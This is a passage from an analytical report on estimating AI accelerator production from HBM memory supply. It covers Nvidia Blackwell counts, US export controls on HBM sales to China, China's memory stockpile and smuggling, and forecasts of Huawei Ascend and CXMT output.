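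Even with these weaknesses, packaging supply makes the extreme cases hard to believe. Building 9 million accelerators would have taken about 540,000 wafers, or 84% of Epoch AI's estimate of supply, and left too little for Google, AMD and Amazon. Building 4.5 million would have taken only 42%, far below the outside estimates of Nvidia's share. The $10 memory price is also hard to believe, because the number of accelerators it implies would have taken 88% of supply. Nvidia may have paid that little for some stacks, but if so, it probably spent less than $23.8 billion on HBM.

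TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025* (2025) reports a JP Morgan forecast of 5.2 million units. The tables above show fewer Blackwells, with about 3.3 million sold and 4.4 million packaged. Shipping delays could explain some of the difference between the forecast and sales. The 800,000 difference between the forecast and the number packaged could mean that the forecast was too high, or that Epoch AI's chip count is too low, as Nvidia's own disclosure also suggests.

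### Accuracy for a year and for a quarter

The method supports an estimate of 6.3 million accelerators packaged in 2025, with an error of roughly 20% either way. The packaging evidence makes the middle of that range more likely than the ends. Estimating sales from this figure requires the inventory accounts, and errors in inventory matter more at that stage because the analyst is subtracting one large estimate from another. If the year-end stock of finished and unfinished Blackwells were 30% larger than estimated, the sales estimate would be about 440,000 accelerators lower.

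This 20% error range is narrower than most of the ranges from Epoch AI's revenue-based method. *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, although Epoch AI is more confident in its Nvidia estimates than in the others. However, the 20% range isn't a formal 90% interval, and it holds only if the price stays between $12.50 and $17.

Production in a single quarter is harder to estimate than production over the full year. The world market estimate for one quarter can easily be wrong by 15%, and uncertainty about the production lag can add a similar error. Combined with the annual error, these make the quarterly estimate uncertain by about 30% either way, not counting errors from assigning inventory to the wrong quarter.

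SK Hynix's half-year figures show how large the timing problem may be. TrendForce, citing Yonhap, reported that the customer believed to be Nvidia bought 10.89 trillion won of SK Hynix products in the first half of 2025. The full-year total leaves 12.37 trillion won for the second half, an increase of only 14%. Epoch AI estimates that the world HBM market grew by 44% between the same two halves. Nvidia may have bought much more from Micron and Samsung in the second half, or Epoch AI may have assigned too much of the year's HBM revenue to that half.

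Comparisons between quarters can be somewhat more accurate than the counts, because a price estimate that is 10% too high in both quarters cancels out of the growth rate. But a rise of 10% or 15% in one quarter could easily come from timing or product mix. The method can detect a doubling over a year with much more confidence.

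## How export controls changed what can be seen of China's memory supply

Until the end of 2024, Chinese companies could buy HBM legally, and analysts could estimate their supply from much the same evidence they used for other buyers. Samsung was the main seller, because it had struggled to win orders from American chip designers. Its Chinese sales counted towards its revenue and world market share, and Korean customs recorded the stacks as they left the country. Analysts could also use the specifications of Huawei's products. Each Ascend 910B, for example, carries 64 GB of HBM2E in four stacks, all of which had to come from abroad.

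Even before the controls took effect, the evidence was patchy, because neither Samsung's accounts nor Korea's export categories showed Chinese HBM purchases separately. Sellers had no reason to hide their sales then, but anyone who now supplies a Chinese chip designer without a licence has a strong reason to, and analysts have had to rely on indirect evidence.

### What the rule covers

The controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its rule requires a licence for HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

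*memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or its package in mm²*

The bureau used density instead of bandwidth so that the control would still apply if a designer switched to a larger number of smaller stacks. The definition also covers memory that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard if it is dense enough.

All the HBM in production at the time exceeded the threshold. Assuming Epoch AI's standard stack footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres, an HBM3 stack with 700 gigabytes per second of bandwidth has a density of nearly 6 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. HBM2E, with 410 to 460 gigabytes per second, has a density of 3.4 to 3.8, and the older HBM2, with 256 gigabytes per second, has a density of 2.1.

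The text of the export control covers HBM2E, which made up most of the high-bandwidth memory China bought. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the control as applying to anything more advanced than HBM2E. An analyst who thought HBM2E was exempt would expect Samsung's legal sales to continue in 2025 and would greatly overestimate China's supply.

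The licence requirement applies to shipments to Macau and to Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. It also applies to shipments anywhere else if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by taking delivery in Singapore. The bureau presumes that it will refuse licences for such buyers but approve them for companies based elsewhere that want to use HBM in China. The rule covers Korean stacks, even though they never enter the United States, because Samsung and SK Hynix make them with US technology.

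The HBM control does not apply to a stack that is packaged with a logic die if the package's main function is processing. Whether the processor needs a licence then depends on its performance. China can therefore legally receive HBM inside accelerators, and a count of loose stacks will leave that memory out.

The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters of HBM didn't have to comply until 31 December. That gave buyers and sellers four weeks to trade legally, knowing that sales to China were about to stop.

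Some legal trade in loose stacks continues. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets companies from the United States and allied countries send stacks with a density below 3.3 to packaging plants in China. On the footprint above, HBM2 would qualify but HBM2E would not. The designer of the finished chip must buy the stacks directly, not through a distributor. If the plant's owner is from outside the allied group, the exporter must also check that the finished chips contain as many stacks as it sent and investigate any difference above 1%.

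These checks produce the kind of data that a stack count needs, but exporters keep the records and only have to show them to the bureau. American export filings don't help much either, because they cover goods that leave the United States, and hardly any HBM does. This limits the use of the separate licence code for HBM that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024) introduced.

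Later amendments seem to have left the HBM threshold unchanged. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised the definition of an advanced DRAM factory, which affects the equipment China can buy to make its own memory. A temporary general licence covering some supply chains that run through China expires for HBM on 31 December 2026.

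The change that most affected China's memory supply concerned finished chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for H200 licences with case-by-case review. The review covers only chips with a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, among other conditions. Nvidia seems to have sold about 100,000 H200s to China by late October. Each has six 24 GB stacks, so together they contained 600,000 stacks, or about 14 million GB. Nvidia's total already includes this memory, so an analyst who also adds it to the supply for Chinese-designed chips will count it twice.

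### How large the stockpile was

Nearly every published figure for China's stockpile goes back to Patel and colleagues' September 2025 report for SemiAnalysis. They estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance date. Other suppliers and routes bring the estimated total to 13 million.

| Estimate | Stacks | Memory at 16 GB per stack | Value at $12–15 per GB |
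|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers and routes | 13 million | 208 million GB | $2.5–3.1 billion |
| Samsung, direct sales | 11.4 million | 182 million GB | $2.2–2.7 billion |
| Samsung, December 2024 only | 7 million | 112 million GB | $1.3–1.7 billion |

The report gives the totals but not the shipment records behind them, so outsiders can't check them directly. It also doesn't give the capacity of each stack. Epoch AI assumes 16 GB because that is what the Ascend 910B uses. If the December stacks held 24 GB each, the same 7 million stacks would contain 168 million GB and would have cost up to $2.5 billion.

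Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, also give a total of 13 million stacks, but they say all of them came from Samsung. They attribute 6 million to purchases by Huawei and Baidu before December and 7 million to the final month. This excludes the 1.6 million that Patel and colleagues attribute to other suppliers and routes. Because the totals match, Grunewald and Akula probably started from the SemiAnalysis total and assumed that Samsung had sold all of it.

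Epoch AI also starts from 13 million stacks and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. All three publications therefore rely on the same estimate, so their agreement is not further evidence for it.

The sources also differ on when the buying happened. Grunewald and Akula note that the US government had been signalling the controls for nine months, and they spread the buying over that period. Epoch AI's notes place all 13 million stacks in the last few months of 2024. Patel and colleagues' total may include some stacks that arrived after the controls, because they mention such stacks in the same passage. If so, Epoch AI counts those stacks twice, since it adds smuggled memory to the 13 million.

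Samsung would have needed about 163,000 wafers to make December's seven million stacks, assuming the yields used earlier for Micron's HBM3E (400 good dies per wafer and 86% of eight-die stacks working). That is more than three and a half times what Micron could process in a month in 2025. The estimate is rough because HBM2E dies differ from HBM3E dies, but Samsung probably shipped much of the December total from stock, which it had months of warning to build up.

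Exports from Samsung's plants fell 62% in January 2025, as one would expect after a rush to beat a deadline. But Korea's exports to Taiwan also halved that month, so the end of Chinese buying can't explain the whole fall.

### Testing the stockpile against the residual

A better test is Epoch AI's residual, the part of world HBM supply left after subtracting what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used. It fell from about $2.65 billion, or 36% of supply, in the last quarter of 2024 to about $940 million, or 15%, in the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI calculates it from memory makers' revenue and American chip production, so it doesn't depend on SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese purchases.

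The December estimate is at least consistent with the residual. At Epoch AI's price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte, seven million 16 GB stacks would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, which is between half and two-thirds of the residual. A residual of only $500 million would have cast serious doubt on the estimate.

The residual also limits how much HBM China could have bought. If Chinese companies had spent the entire $2.65 billion on HBM2E, they would have received 11 million to 14 million stacks. The full stockpile of 13 million stacks could have arrived in that quarter only if buyers other than China and the four American designers bought very little HBM. That is hard to believe, which makes the longer buying period in Grunewald and Akula's account more likely. Over the whole of 2024, the stockpile would account for only $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion of a residual of about $6 billion.

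Epoch AI goes further and treats the size of the fourth-quarter residual as a sign of stockpiling. The percentage is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The four designers took between 64% and 68% of supply throughout 2024, so the residual was already about a third of the market before the rush began. How much of the $2.65 billion was unusual depends on what a normal quarter would have looked like:

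| Assumption about a normal quarter | Normal residual | Excess in Q4 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of supply as in the first three quarters of 2024 | $2.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Same amount as in Q3 2024 | $1.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Same amount as in Q1 2025 | $0.9 billion | $1.7 billion |

Only the last row reaches the $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion that the December estimate requires. It is also the best of the three comparisons. Chinese companies were already buying HBM in the earlier quarters of 2024, so the first two rows subtract part of their demand as if it were normal. By the first quarter of 2025, legal sales of loose stacks to them had nearly ended.

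At the same prices, $1.7 billion would buy 7 million to 9 million stacks, which is an estimate of China's total purchases that quarter. If 7 million of those arrived in December, at most 2 million arrived in October and November together, which seems low for buyers who had known for months that export controls were coming. The December figure may be somewhat too high, or the residual too low. Either way, the comparison supports the rough size of China's purchases, but it is much weaker evidence of how many stacks arrived in any one month.

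The residual is a small difference between two large estimates, so modest errors in either one change it a lot. If the American designers' use stays at about $4.85 billion, an error of five percentage points in SK Hynix's market share puts the residual anywhere between $2.0 billion and $3.4 billion.

The timing of packaging affects the residual as much. If the four designers put 10% of their first-quarter HBM, or about $560 million, into packages a few weeks earlier than Epoch AI assumes, the residual would be $2.1 billion in the fourth quarter and $1.5 billion in the first. Most of the apparent collapse in Chinese demand would disappear.

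Samsung's sales to China affect Epoch AI's world total only through Counterpoint's estimate of SK Hynix's market share. If Counterpoint missed some of Samsung's December sales, it overestimated SK Hynix's share, and both the world total and the residual are too low.

Part of the residual also went to untracked buyers such as Microsoft and Meta, or into stocks held by Google's and Amazon's partners. Some of the memory Chinese companies bought was for chips they were building at the time, so it added to their supply but not to a stockpile. These other uses don't explain why the residual fell by $1.7 billion in one quarter, but the end of legal Chinese buying does.

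### What teardowns can identify

Taking a chip apart is the most direct way to find out where its memory came from. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix and logic dies from TSMC. This confirms that Huawei still relied on foreign memory well after the controls began, and that Samsung wasn't the only source.

Huawei could have bought those stacks legally in 2024, so finding them in a teardown doesn't show that anyone broke the rules. A teardown of one or a few chips also doesn't show how the whole year's production was supplied, since Huawei may have used different memory in different batches.

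The generation of the memory can narrow down when it arrived. China's stockpile was largely eight-die HBM2E, so if a future teardown found Korean HBM3E in a Chinese accelerator, the stacks would be much less likely to have come from the stockpile. Such a finding may soon be possible. *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026) reports that Huawei told some customers that its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, will contain a substantial proportion of Samsung and SK Hynix memory. The finding would not be conclusive, because some HBM3E could have entered China legally before the end of 2024.

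Photographs can sometimes show that a chip doesn't use HBM. A purported image of Huawei's Ascend 950PR shows what look like memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and Epoch AI concludes that they are probably closer to LPDDR. An analyst who assumed that every Ascend chip uses HBM would overestimate how much foreign memory Huawei needed.

### Estimating volume from distributors' revenue

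The main public evidence of how much HBM was smuggled is the monthly revenue published by two companies, CoAsia and Faraday, which Epoch AI describes as Samsung distributors. Patel and colleagues allege that HBM reached China through these companies after the controls took effect. Neither that report nor Epoch AI's includes a response from the two companies, and a jump in revenue doesn't prove that a distributor broke any law.

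Epoch AI turns the revenue into memory with a simple calculation:

*smuggled GB = (revenue − normal revenue) ÷ price per GB*

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled stacks saved Huawei enough of its stockpile in 2025 to build about 150,000 more Ascend 910Cs, which carry 128 GB each. It assumes a packaging yield of 80%, a memory price of $15 per gigabyte, and that 80% of the memory went to Huawei. These figures imply that Huawei received about 24 million GB and China as a whole about 30 million GB, which would put the unusual revenue at around $450 million.

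For 2026, Epoch AI estimates there will be enough memory for 80,000 units of the 96 GB version of a newer chip, the Ascend 950DT. Assuming the same packaging yield and the same share for Huawei, that comes to about 12 million GB for all of China.

| Flow of memory into China | Million GB |
|---|---|
| Stockpile, if all 13 million stacks held 16 GB | 208 |
| Smuggled in 2025, implied by Epoch AI's estimate | 30 |
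| Smuggled in 2026, implied by Epoch AI's estimate | 12 |
| Inside H200s that Nvidia sold legally in 2026 | 14 |

On these figures, smuggling in 2025 brought in about a seventh as much memory as the stockpile. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and advises readers to treat it as a scenario. The weakest input is the two companies' normal revenue. An excess of $450 million over a year is $37.5 million a month. If $10 million of that monthly excess was growth in their ordinary business, the true excess was $27.5 million a month and the estimate is more than a third too high. Any HBM that reached China through other sellers would make the estimate too low.

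Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped after they made their allegations public, because the companies' revenue then returned to normal. They add that other sources could exist, which revenue from two companies can't rule out. Buyers who read the coverage would also know to use a different seller.

The residual can't confirm or rule out smuggling on this scale either. It was about $3.5 billion for all of 2025, nearly eight times the implied value of the smuggled memory. Micron's and Goldman Sachs's estimates of the 2025 market differ by $1 billion, which is more than twice that value. The residual is more useful for assessing a stockpile worth billions of dollars.

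### A $4,000 stack

In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* provided a new kind of evidence, a street price. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, quotes a Shenzhen broker from that report who put the current price of a stack at about $4,000. According to 한, the broker meant HBM3E and said the same stack had cost hundreds of dollars a year earlier. All of this coverage relies on one report, and the price comes from one broker with an interest in making the goods sound valuable.

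For a stack of 24 GB or 36 GB, $4,000 is $111 to $167 per gigabyte, or eight to twelve times TrendForce's average price for 2026. An Ascend 950DT has four positions for HBM, so filling them would cost $16,000. Epoch AI guesses that the accelerator sells for around $20,000. Huawei could hardly build many to sell at that price using grey-market memory, which may be why it has reportedly asked some customers to find their own HBM.

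The earlier price of smuggled HBM3E, hundreds of dollars, was close to what SK Hynix's and Samsung's legal customers were paying at the end of 2025. Smuggled memory therefore seems to have carried little or no premium then, possibly because few Chinese companies wanted it. The Ascend 910C used HBM2E, which Huawei still had in its stockpile. Huawei's newer designs need faster memory, at a time when the stockpile is running out and HBM is scarce everywhere.

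A higher price could mean that smugglers are bringing fewer stacks into China, or that they are bringing in more but demand is growing faster. A tenfold rise would also give new sellers a strong reason to enter the trade.

The grey-market price creates a problem for estimates based on revenue. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 implies about $180 million of unusual sales at $15 per gigabyte. If the sellers had charged $4,000 a stack, the same money would have bought 45,000 stacks, or between 1.1 million and 1.6 million GB, around a tenth of the 12 million GB in the table. The true effect is probably smaller, because prices rose during the year and the final broker may keep much of the markup. Still, applying a contract price to grey-market revenue in late 2026 could overstate volume by a large factor.

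Huawei's request that its customers buy their own memory will also make the trade harder to measure. When one company buys nearly all the memory, its production gives some indication of how much arrived. That indication becomes less reliable if dozens of customers buy separately, because some of them may hold stacks for months before Huawei can use them.

### Official investigations

Government investigators can get records that analysts can't, including invoices and customs declarations for individual shipments. There is a precedent in logic chips. In 2024, dies made by TSMC turned up in a Huawei product, and the US government then opened an investigation. It later reportedly ordered TSMC to stop exporting AI chips to China.

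The same could happen with memory. The Information suggests that Samsung and SK Hynix could face US scrutiny if their stacks appear in Chinese accelerators, even if neither company sold them to China. SK Hynix responded that it complies with the relevant laws. Grunewald and Akula have called on the Bureau of Industry and Security to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly broke the controls, but they describe its enforcement staff as badly short of resources.

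There seems to be no official public estimate of how much HBM has reached China illegally. A successful prosecution would probably establish how many stacks one seller supplied over a particular period, which would set a minimum for the total. Analysts could also test the revenue method by comparing that number with the amount they had inferred from the seller's monthly accounts.

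## Estimating Chinese accelerator production from memory supply

Huawei makes most of China's AI accelerators and sells them under the name Ascend. Analysts estimate its output from its memory supply because it seems able to get far more logic dies than HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese factories could make logic dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if they put all their advanced capacity into Ascend chips. They expected Chinese-made memory to be enough for about 300,000. If the gap is close to that large, memory limits production, and dividing the memory supply by the amount used per chip gives an estimate of output rather than just an upper bound.

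### How much memory an Ascend carries

| Accelerator | Stacks | Total memory | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 4 × 16 GB | 64 GB | HBM2E |
| Ascend 910C | 8 × 16 GB | 128 GB | HBM2E |
| Ascend 950PR | None | 128 GB | Probably similar to LPDDR |
| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 4 × 24 GB | 96 GB | HBM3 class or better |
| Ascend 950DT, larger version | 4 × 36 GB | 144 GB | HBM3 class or better |

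The two 950 chips use the same logic die, but Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage at which a model processes its prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less bandwidth than decode, the stage at which the model generates its answer. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes per second, half as much as the 910C's. The 950DT is for decode, and its memory moves 4 terabytes per second.

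The stack sizes for the 950DT are partly inferred. Huawei's documentation lists four stacks for the chip and the same bandwidth for its 96 GB and 144 GB versions. Epoch AI points out that a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack would have 108 GB and only 3 terabytes per second, so the 96 GB version probably has four shorter stacks of eight dies each. Assuming the wrong version would make the chip count badly wrong, since the memory in 240,000 of the smaller chips would fill only 160,000 of the larger ones.

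### What was left of the stockpile

Epoch AI starts from the 13 million foreign stacks that Chinese companies are thought to have bought before the export controls. It gives Huawei 80% of them and subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and in 2025:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share | 13 million × 16 GB × 80% | 166.4 million GB |
| Used in 910Bs | 300,000 × 64 GB ÷ 0.8 | 24.0 million GB |
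| Used in 910Cs | 610,000 × 128 GB ÷ 0.8 | 97.6 million GB |
| Left for 2026 | 166.4 − 24.0 − 97.6 | 44.8 million GB |
| Further 910Cs | 44.8 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB | 280,000 |

The 0.8 is the packaging yield. It applies both to the memory Huawei has already used from its stockpile and to the memory that remains, because Huawei loses the memory in packages that fail.

The remainder is sensitive to both 80% figures. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks, or if only 70% of its packages worked, it would have enough memory left for 150,000 more 910Cs. If either figure were 90%, it would have enough for 410,000. If both were 70%, Huawei would have started 2026 with memory for only 36,000.

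These two assumptions also explain why published figures for the whole stockpile differ. Patel and colleagues calculate that it was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and Grunewald and Akula repeat that number. At eight stacks per 910C, 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million only if every package works and Huawei gets every stack. With Epoch AI's two deductions, they are enough for 1.04 million.

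The more important disagreement is about when the stockpile ran out. Patel and colleagues expected China to exhaust its foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei was still using it in 2026. The difference may come from assumptions about when the stacks arrived. If they arrived late in 2024, as Epoch AI estimates, none could have gone into chips that Huawei made earlier that year. But if the purchases were spread over most of 2024, some of the stacks were already in finished accelerators by December.

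Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all of these chips were made with stockpiled memory at an 80% packaging yield, their production used at least 157 million GB. That would leave about 9 million GB of Huawei's share, enough for 58,000 more 910Cs instead of 280,000. The true figure is probably between these two, because Huawei must have made some of its 2024 chips with memory it bought before the stockpiling began.

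### The 2026 estimate by memory source

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026:

| Source of memory | Accelerator | Units | Memory in working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably from China | 950PR | 750,000 | 96 million GB |
| Stockpile, including stacks saved by smuggling in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 55 million GB |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT, 96 GB | 240,000 | 23 million GB |
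| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT, 96 GB | 80,000 | 8 million GB |

The 430,000 is the 280,000 from the stockpile calculation plus the 150,000 that smuggling saved in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled stacks were HBM3 or HBM3E and that Huawei put them into 910Cs, which requires the 910C to accept more than one generation of memory. Epoch AI rules out HBM2E for the 950DT because the specifications don't match, but oddly doesn't apply a similar test to the 910C. This hardly affects the total, however. If Huawei had kept the smuggled stacks for the 950DT, they would have been enough for about 200,000 of the 96 GB version.

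Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But Epoch AI took half of that total, the 750,000 950PRs, from a press report of Huawei's plans instead of calculating it from memory supply, so that half would naturally agree with another Huawei plan. The match can support only the other half, and even there the comparison is with a shipment target, not a count of chips built.

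### Why the 950PR breaks the proxy

An HBM count would miss Huawei's Ascend 950PR. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 86 million GB of HBM ends up in working Ascend chips in 2026, at an average of 114 GB per chip that uses HBM. Dividing the total by that average gives about 750,000 accelerators, which is half of what Huawei makes.

An HBM count would leave out about 43% of the computing capacity of Huawei's 2026 production, though only 31% of the memory bandwidth. A 950 has about half the speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the 750,000 950PRs that the count misses are worth roughly 380,000 H100-equivalents, out of Epoch AI's total of 880,000.

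Adding a separate count for the 950PR's memory wouldn't fix this, because most LPDDR, unlike HBM, goes into phones and laptops. The 950PRs would need about 120 million GB, including packaging losses. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds roughly three times as much as the 960 GB estimated earlier for a wafer of Micron's HBM, so this would take around 3,500 wafers a month. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker and the likely supplier, can process 320,000 a month, according to Counterpoint Research. Even if CXMT needs twice as many wafers as Micron would, the 950PR would take up about 2% of its capacity, so Huawei could double production without visibly changing CXMT's output.

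A count of logic dies would include both 950 models, but outsiders have little evidence of how many usable dies Huawei gets. The 950PR's memory type is also uncertain. Its identification rests mainly on one purported photograph and the chip's low bandwidth, and Epoch AI acknowledges that CXMT may have made Huawei a custom memory somewhere between LPDDR and HBM.

### From CXMT's wafers to Ascends

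To estimate Chinese HBM output, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers that CXMT starts for HBM each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025, then 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

At 30,000 wafers a month, the total for 2026 would be 360,000. Epoch AI adjusts this by treating SemiAnalysis's figures as the rate CXMT reaches at the end of each year, and by allowing five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. Together, these adjustments cut the estimated number of Ascends by a factor of four.

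A straight-line increase in wafer starts roughly reproduces this:

| Assumption | Wafers behind 2026 accelerators |
|---|---|
| 30,000 a month all year | 360,000 |
| Steady rise from 5,000 to 30,000 | 210,000 |
| Steady rise and a five-month lag | 106,000 |
| Steady rise and an eight-month lag | 63,000 |

The third row covers wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026 and shows a 3.4-fold reduction, assuming that CXMT's HBM starts rose from zero during 2025. The reduction would be 4.2-fold if CXMT started almost no HBM wafers before the end of 2025, so Epoch AI's factor of four is about right for these inputs.

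The five-month lag may be too short, because a company making a new product is unlikely to be faster than Micron. If the stacks alone take six months, as in the earlier forecast for Micron, and packaging takes another eight weeks, the lag is about eight months. That would reduce the estimate from 240,000 Ascends to around 140,000.

The timing adjustments matter much less once growth slows. For 2027, adjusting for a steady rise and a five-month lag reduces the simple total of 660,000 wafers by a factor of only 1.7.

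The wafer estimate also implies a yield that can be compared with other evidence. At an 80% packaging yield, 240,000 chips with 96 GB each require 28.8 million GB. If Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output plus XMC's tenth, CXMT must make about 34 million GB, or 1.4 million stacks of 24 GB. Over 90,000 wafers (a quarter of 360,000), that is about 375 GB per wafer, or 125 DRAM dies of 3 GB in working stacks. A wafer holds about 520 such dies, so 24% of them end up in stacks that CXMT can sell.

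Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis models a yield of around 25% for CXMT's eight-die HBM3, almost the same as Epoch AI's. The agreement shows that the calculation is internally consistent, but Epoch AI may well have taken its yields from SemiAnalysis along with the wafer starts.

XMC contributes about 28,000 of the 240,000 Ascends. Little public evidence seems to support the assumption that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, but even if XMC made none, the estimate for Chinese memory would fall by only 12%.

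### What CXMT's filings reveal

CXMT applied to list its shares in Shanghai at the end of 2025, which forced it to publish much more about its business. The filings barely mention HBM. The glossary in CXMT's draft prospectus defines DDR, LPDDR and GDDR but not HBM. The company planned to spend the money it raised on upgrading its wafer production lines, improving its DRAM technology and researching future DRAM. Tom's Hardware puts these three projects at 29.5 billion yuan and notes that none is specifically for HBM. CXMT could still pay for HBM from the roughly 28 billion yuan it described as working capital, or from its profits.

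CXMT's revenue breakdown is more useful because it puts an upper bound on its HBM sales. Yicai Global's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* reports that DDR brought in 32% of 2025 revenue and LPDDR 66%, which leaves about 2% for all other products. Total revenue was 61.8 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026), so those other products brought in about 1.2 billion yuan, or $170 million. If all of that came from HBM at $15 per gigabyte, CXMT sold about 11 million GB.

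That is 9% of the 122 million GB that Huawei used in Epoch AI's stockpile calculation. The real amount was probably much smaller, because the 2% also covers everything else that CXMT sells. Ignoring Chinese HBM in 2025 therefore can't have distorted Epoch AI's stockpile figure much.

The same test will be less useful for 2026. CXMT forecast revenue of 110 billion to 120 billion yuan for the first half. The 34 million GB of HBM implied by Epoch AI's estimate would be worth about 3.7 billion yuan at $15 per gigabyte. Even if second-half revenue only matches the first half's, HBM would be about 1.6% of the annual total, which is small enough that rounding in CXMT's product shares could hide it.

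CXMT also has a strong commercial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. For established producers, each gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. With a yield of 24%, instead of the roughly 60% assumed earlier for Micron, CXMT would give up seven to eight gigabytes. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to add 85,000 wafers a month of DRAM capacity in 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Chinese chipmaker directs $4.4 billion toward conventional memory*, and its HBM figures account for only 25,000 of these. CXMT could move those 25,000 back to ordinary memory, as SK Hynix did with its own wafers when its HBM4 was late, unless the government or customers persuade it not to.

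### Evidence from late 2026

In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, meaning early batches run before the process is fully proven, and suggests that mass production could follow in 2027.

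The most detailed account is Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published on 28 October. Its two unnamed sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one source expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E.

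The reported 25% yield fits Epoch AI's estimate if it covers the whole process from wafer to finished stack. Reuters describes it only as the share of chips coming off the line that meet specifications. If the 25% refers to stacking alone, and 60% of the DRAM dies pass testing before stacking, 15% of dies end up in working stacks. CXMT would then get about 230 GB from a wafer instead of 375 GB, and Huawei could make around 150,000 Ascends with Chinese memory.

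The timing is harder to reconcile with the estimate. To have 240,000 950DTs ready by the end of 2026, Huawei would need more than a million Chinese stacks by about October, when Reuters' sources were still expecting limited production to start. The 950DT also probably can't use an ordinary eight-die HBM3 stack, because reaching 24 GB with eight dies requires 3 GB dies and the usual HBM3 die holds 2 GB. CXMT may have been making a suitable HBM3 product that the press hasn't described. If not, most of the 240,000 should be counted as 2027 production.

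Huawei's schedule also suggests that Epoch AI's estimate, which includes 320,000 950DTs for the year, may be too high. Huawei planned to release the chip in the fourth quarter. By Patel and colleagues' figures, it made about 163,000 910Cs in an average quarter of 2025. Making twice as many of a new chip in its first quarter would be difficult, although Huawei may have started production before the release.

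If none of the 950DTs with Chinese memory are ready in 2026, Epoch AI's total falls from 1.5 million to 1.26 million. The number of Ascends with HBM falls by almost a third, from 750,000 to 510,000, and nearly all of the remaining 510,000 would rely on foreign memory.

Accelerator prices are also consistent with a shortage. Reuters reports that the designers Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their accelerator prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production. But ordinary DRAM also became much more expensive in 2026, so the increases don't show how much HBM the companies were getting.

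### Three forecasts of Chinese HBM

Patel and colleagues had earlier forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula's best guess was that Chinese companies would make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for about 600,000 accelerators.

The word "dies" seems to be a mistake. Grunewald and Akula assume eight stacks per accelerator and a yield of 70%:

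*7 million stacks × 0.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 610,000 accelerators*

If the 7 million figure counted DRAM dies, at eight per stack, it would equal 875,000 stacks, enough for only 77,000 accelerators. The conclusion therefore holds only if the figure counts stacks.

The three forecasts make different assumptions about what happens to the memory after it leaves the factory. The next table lists these assumptions, using the stack count implied by Epoch AI's estimate. The last row applies Epoch AI's assumptions to all three supply figures.

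| | Patel and colleagues | Grunewald and Akula | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
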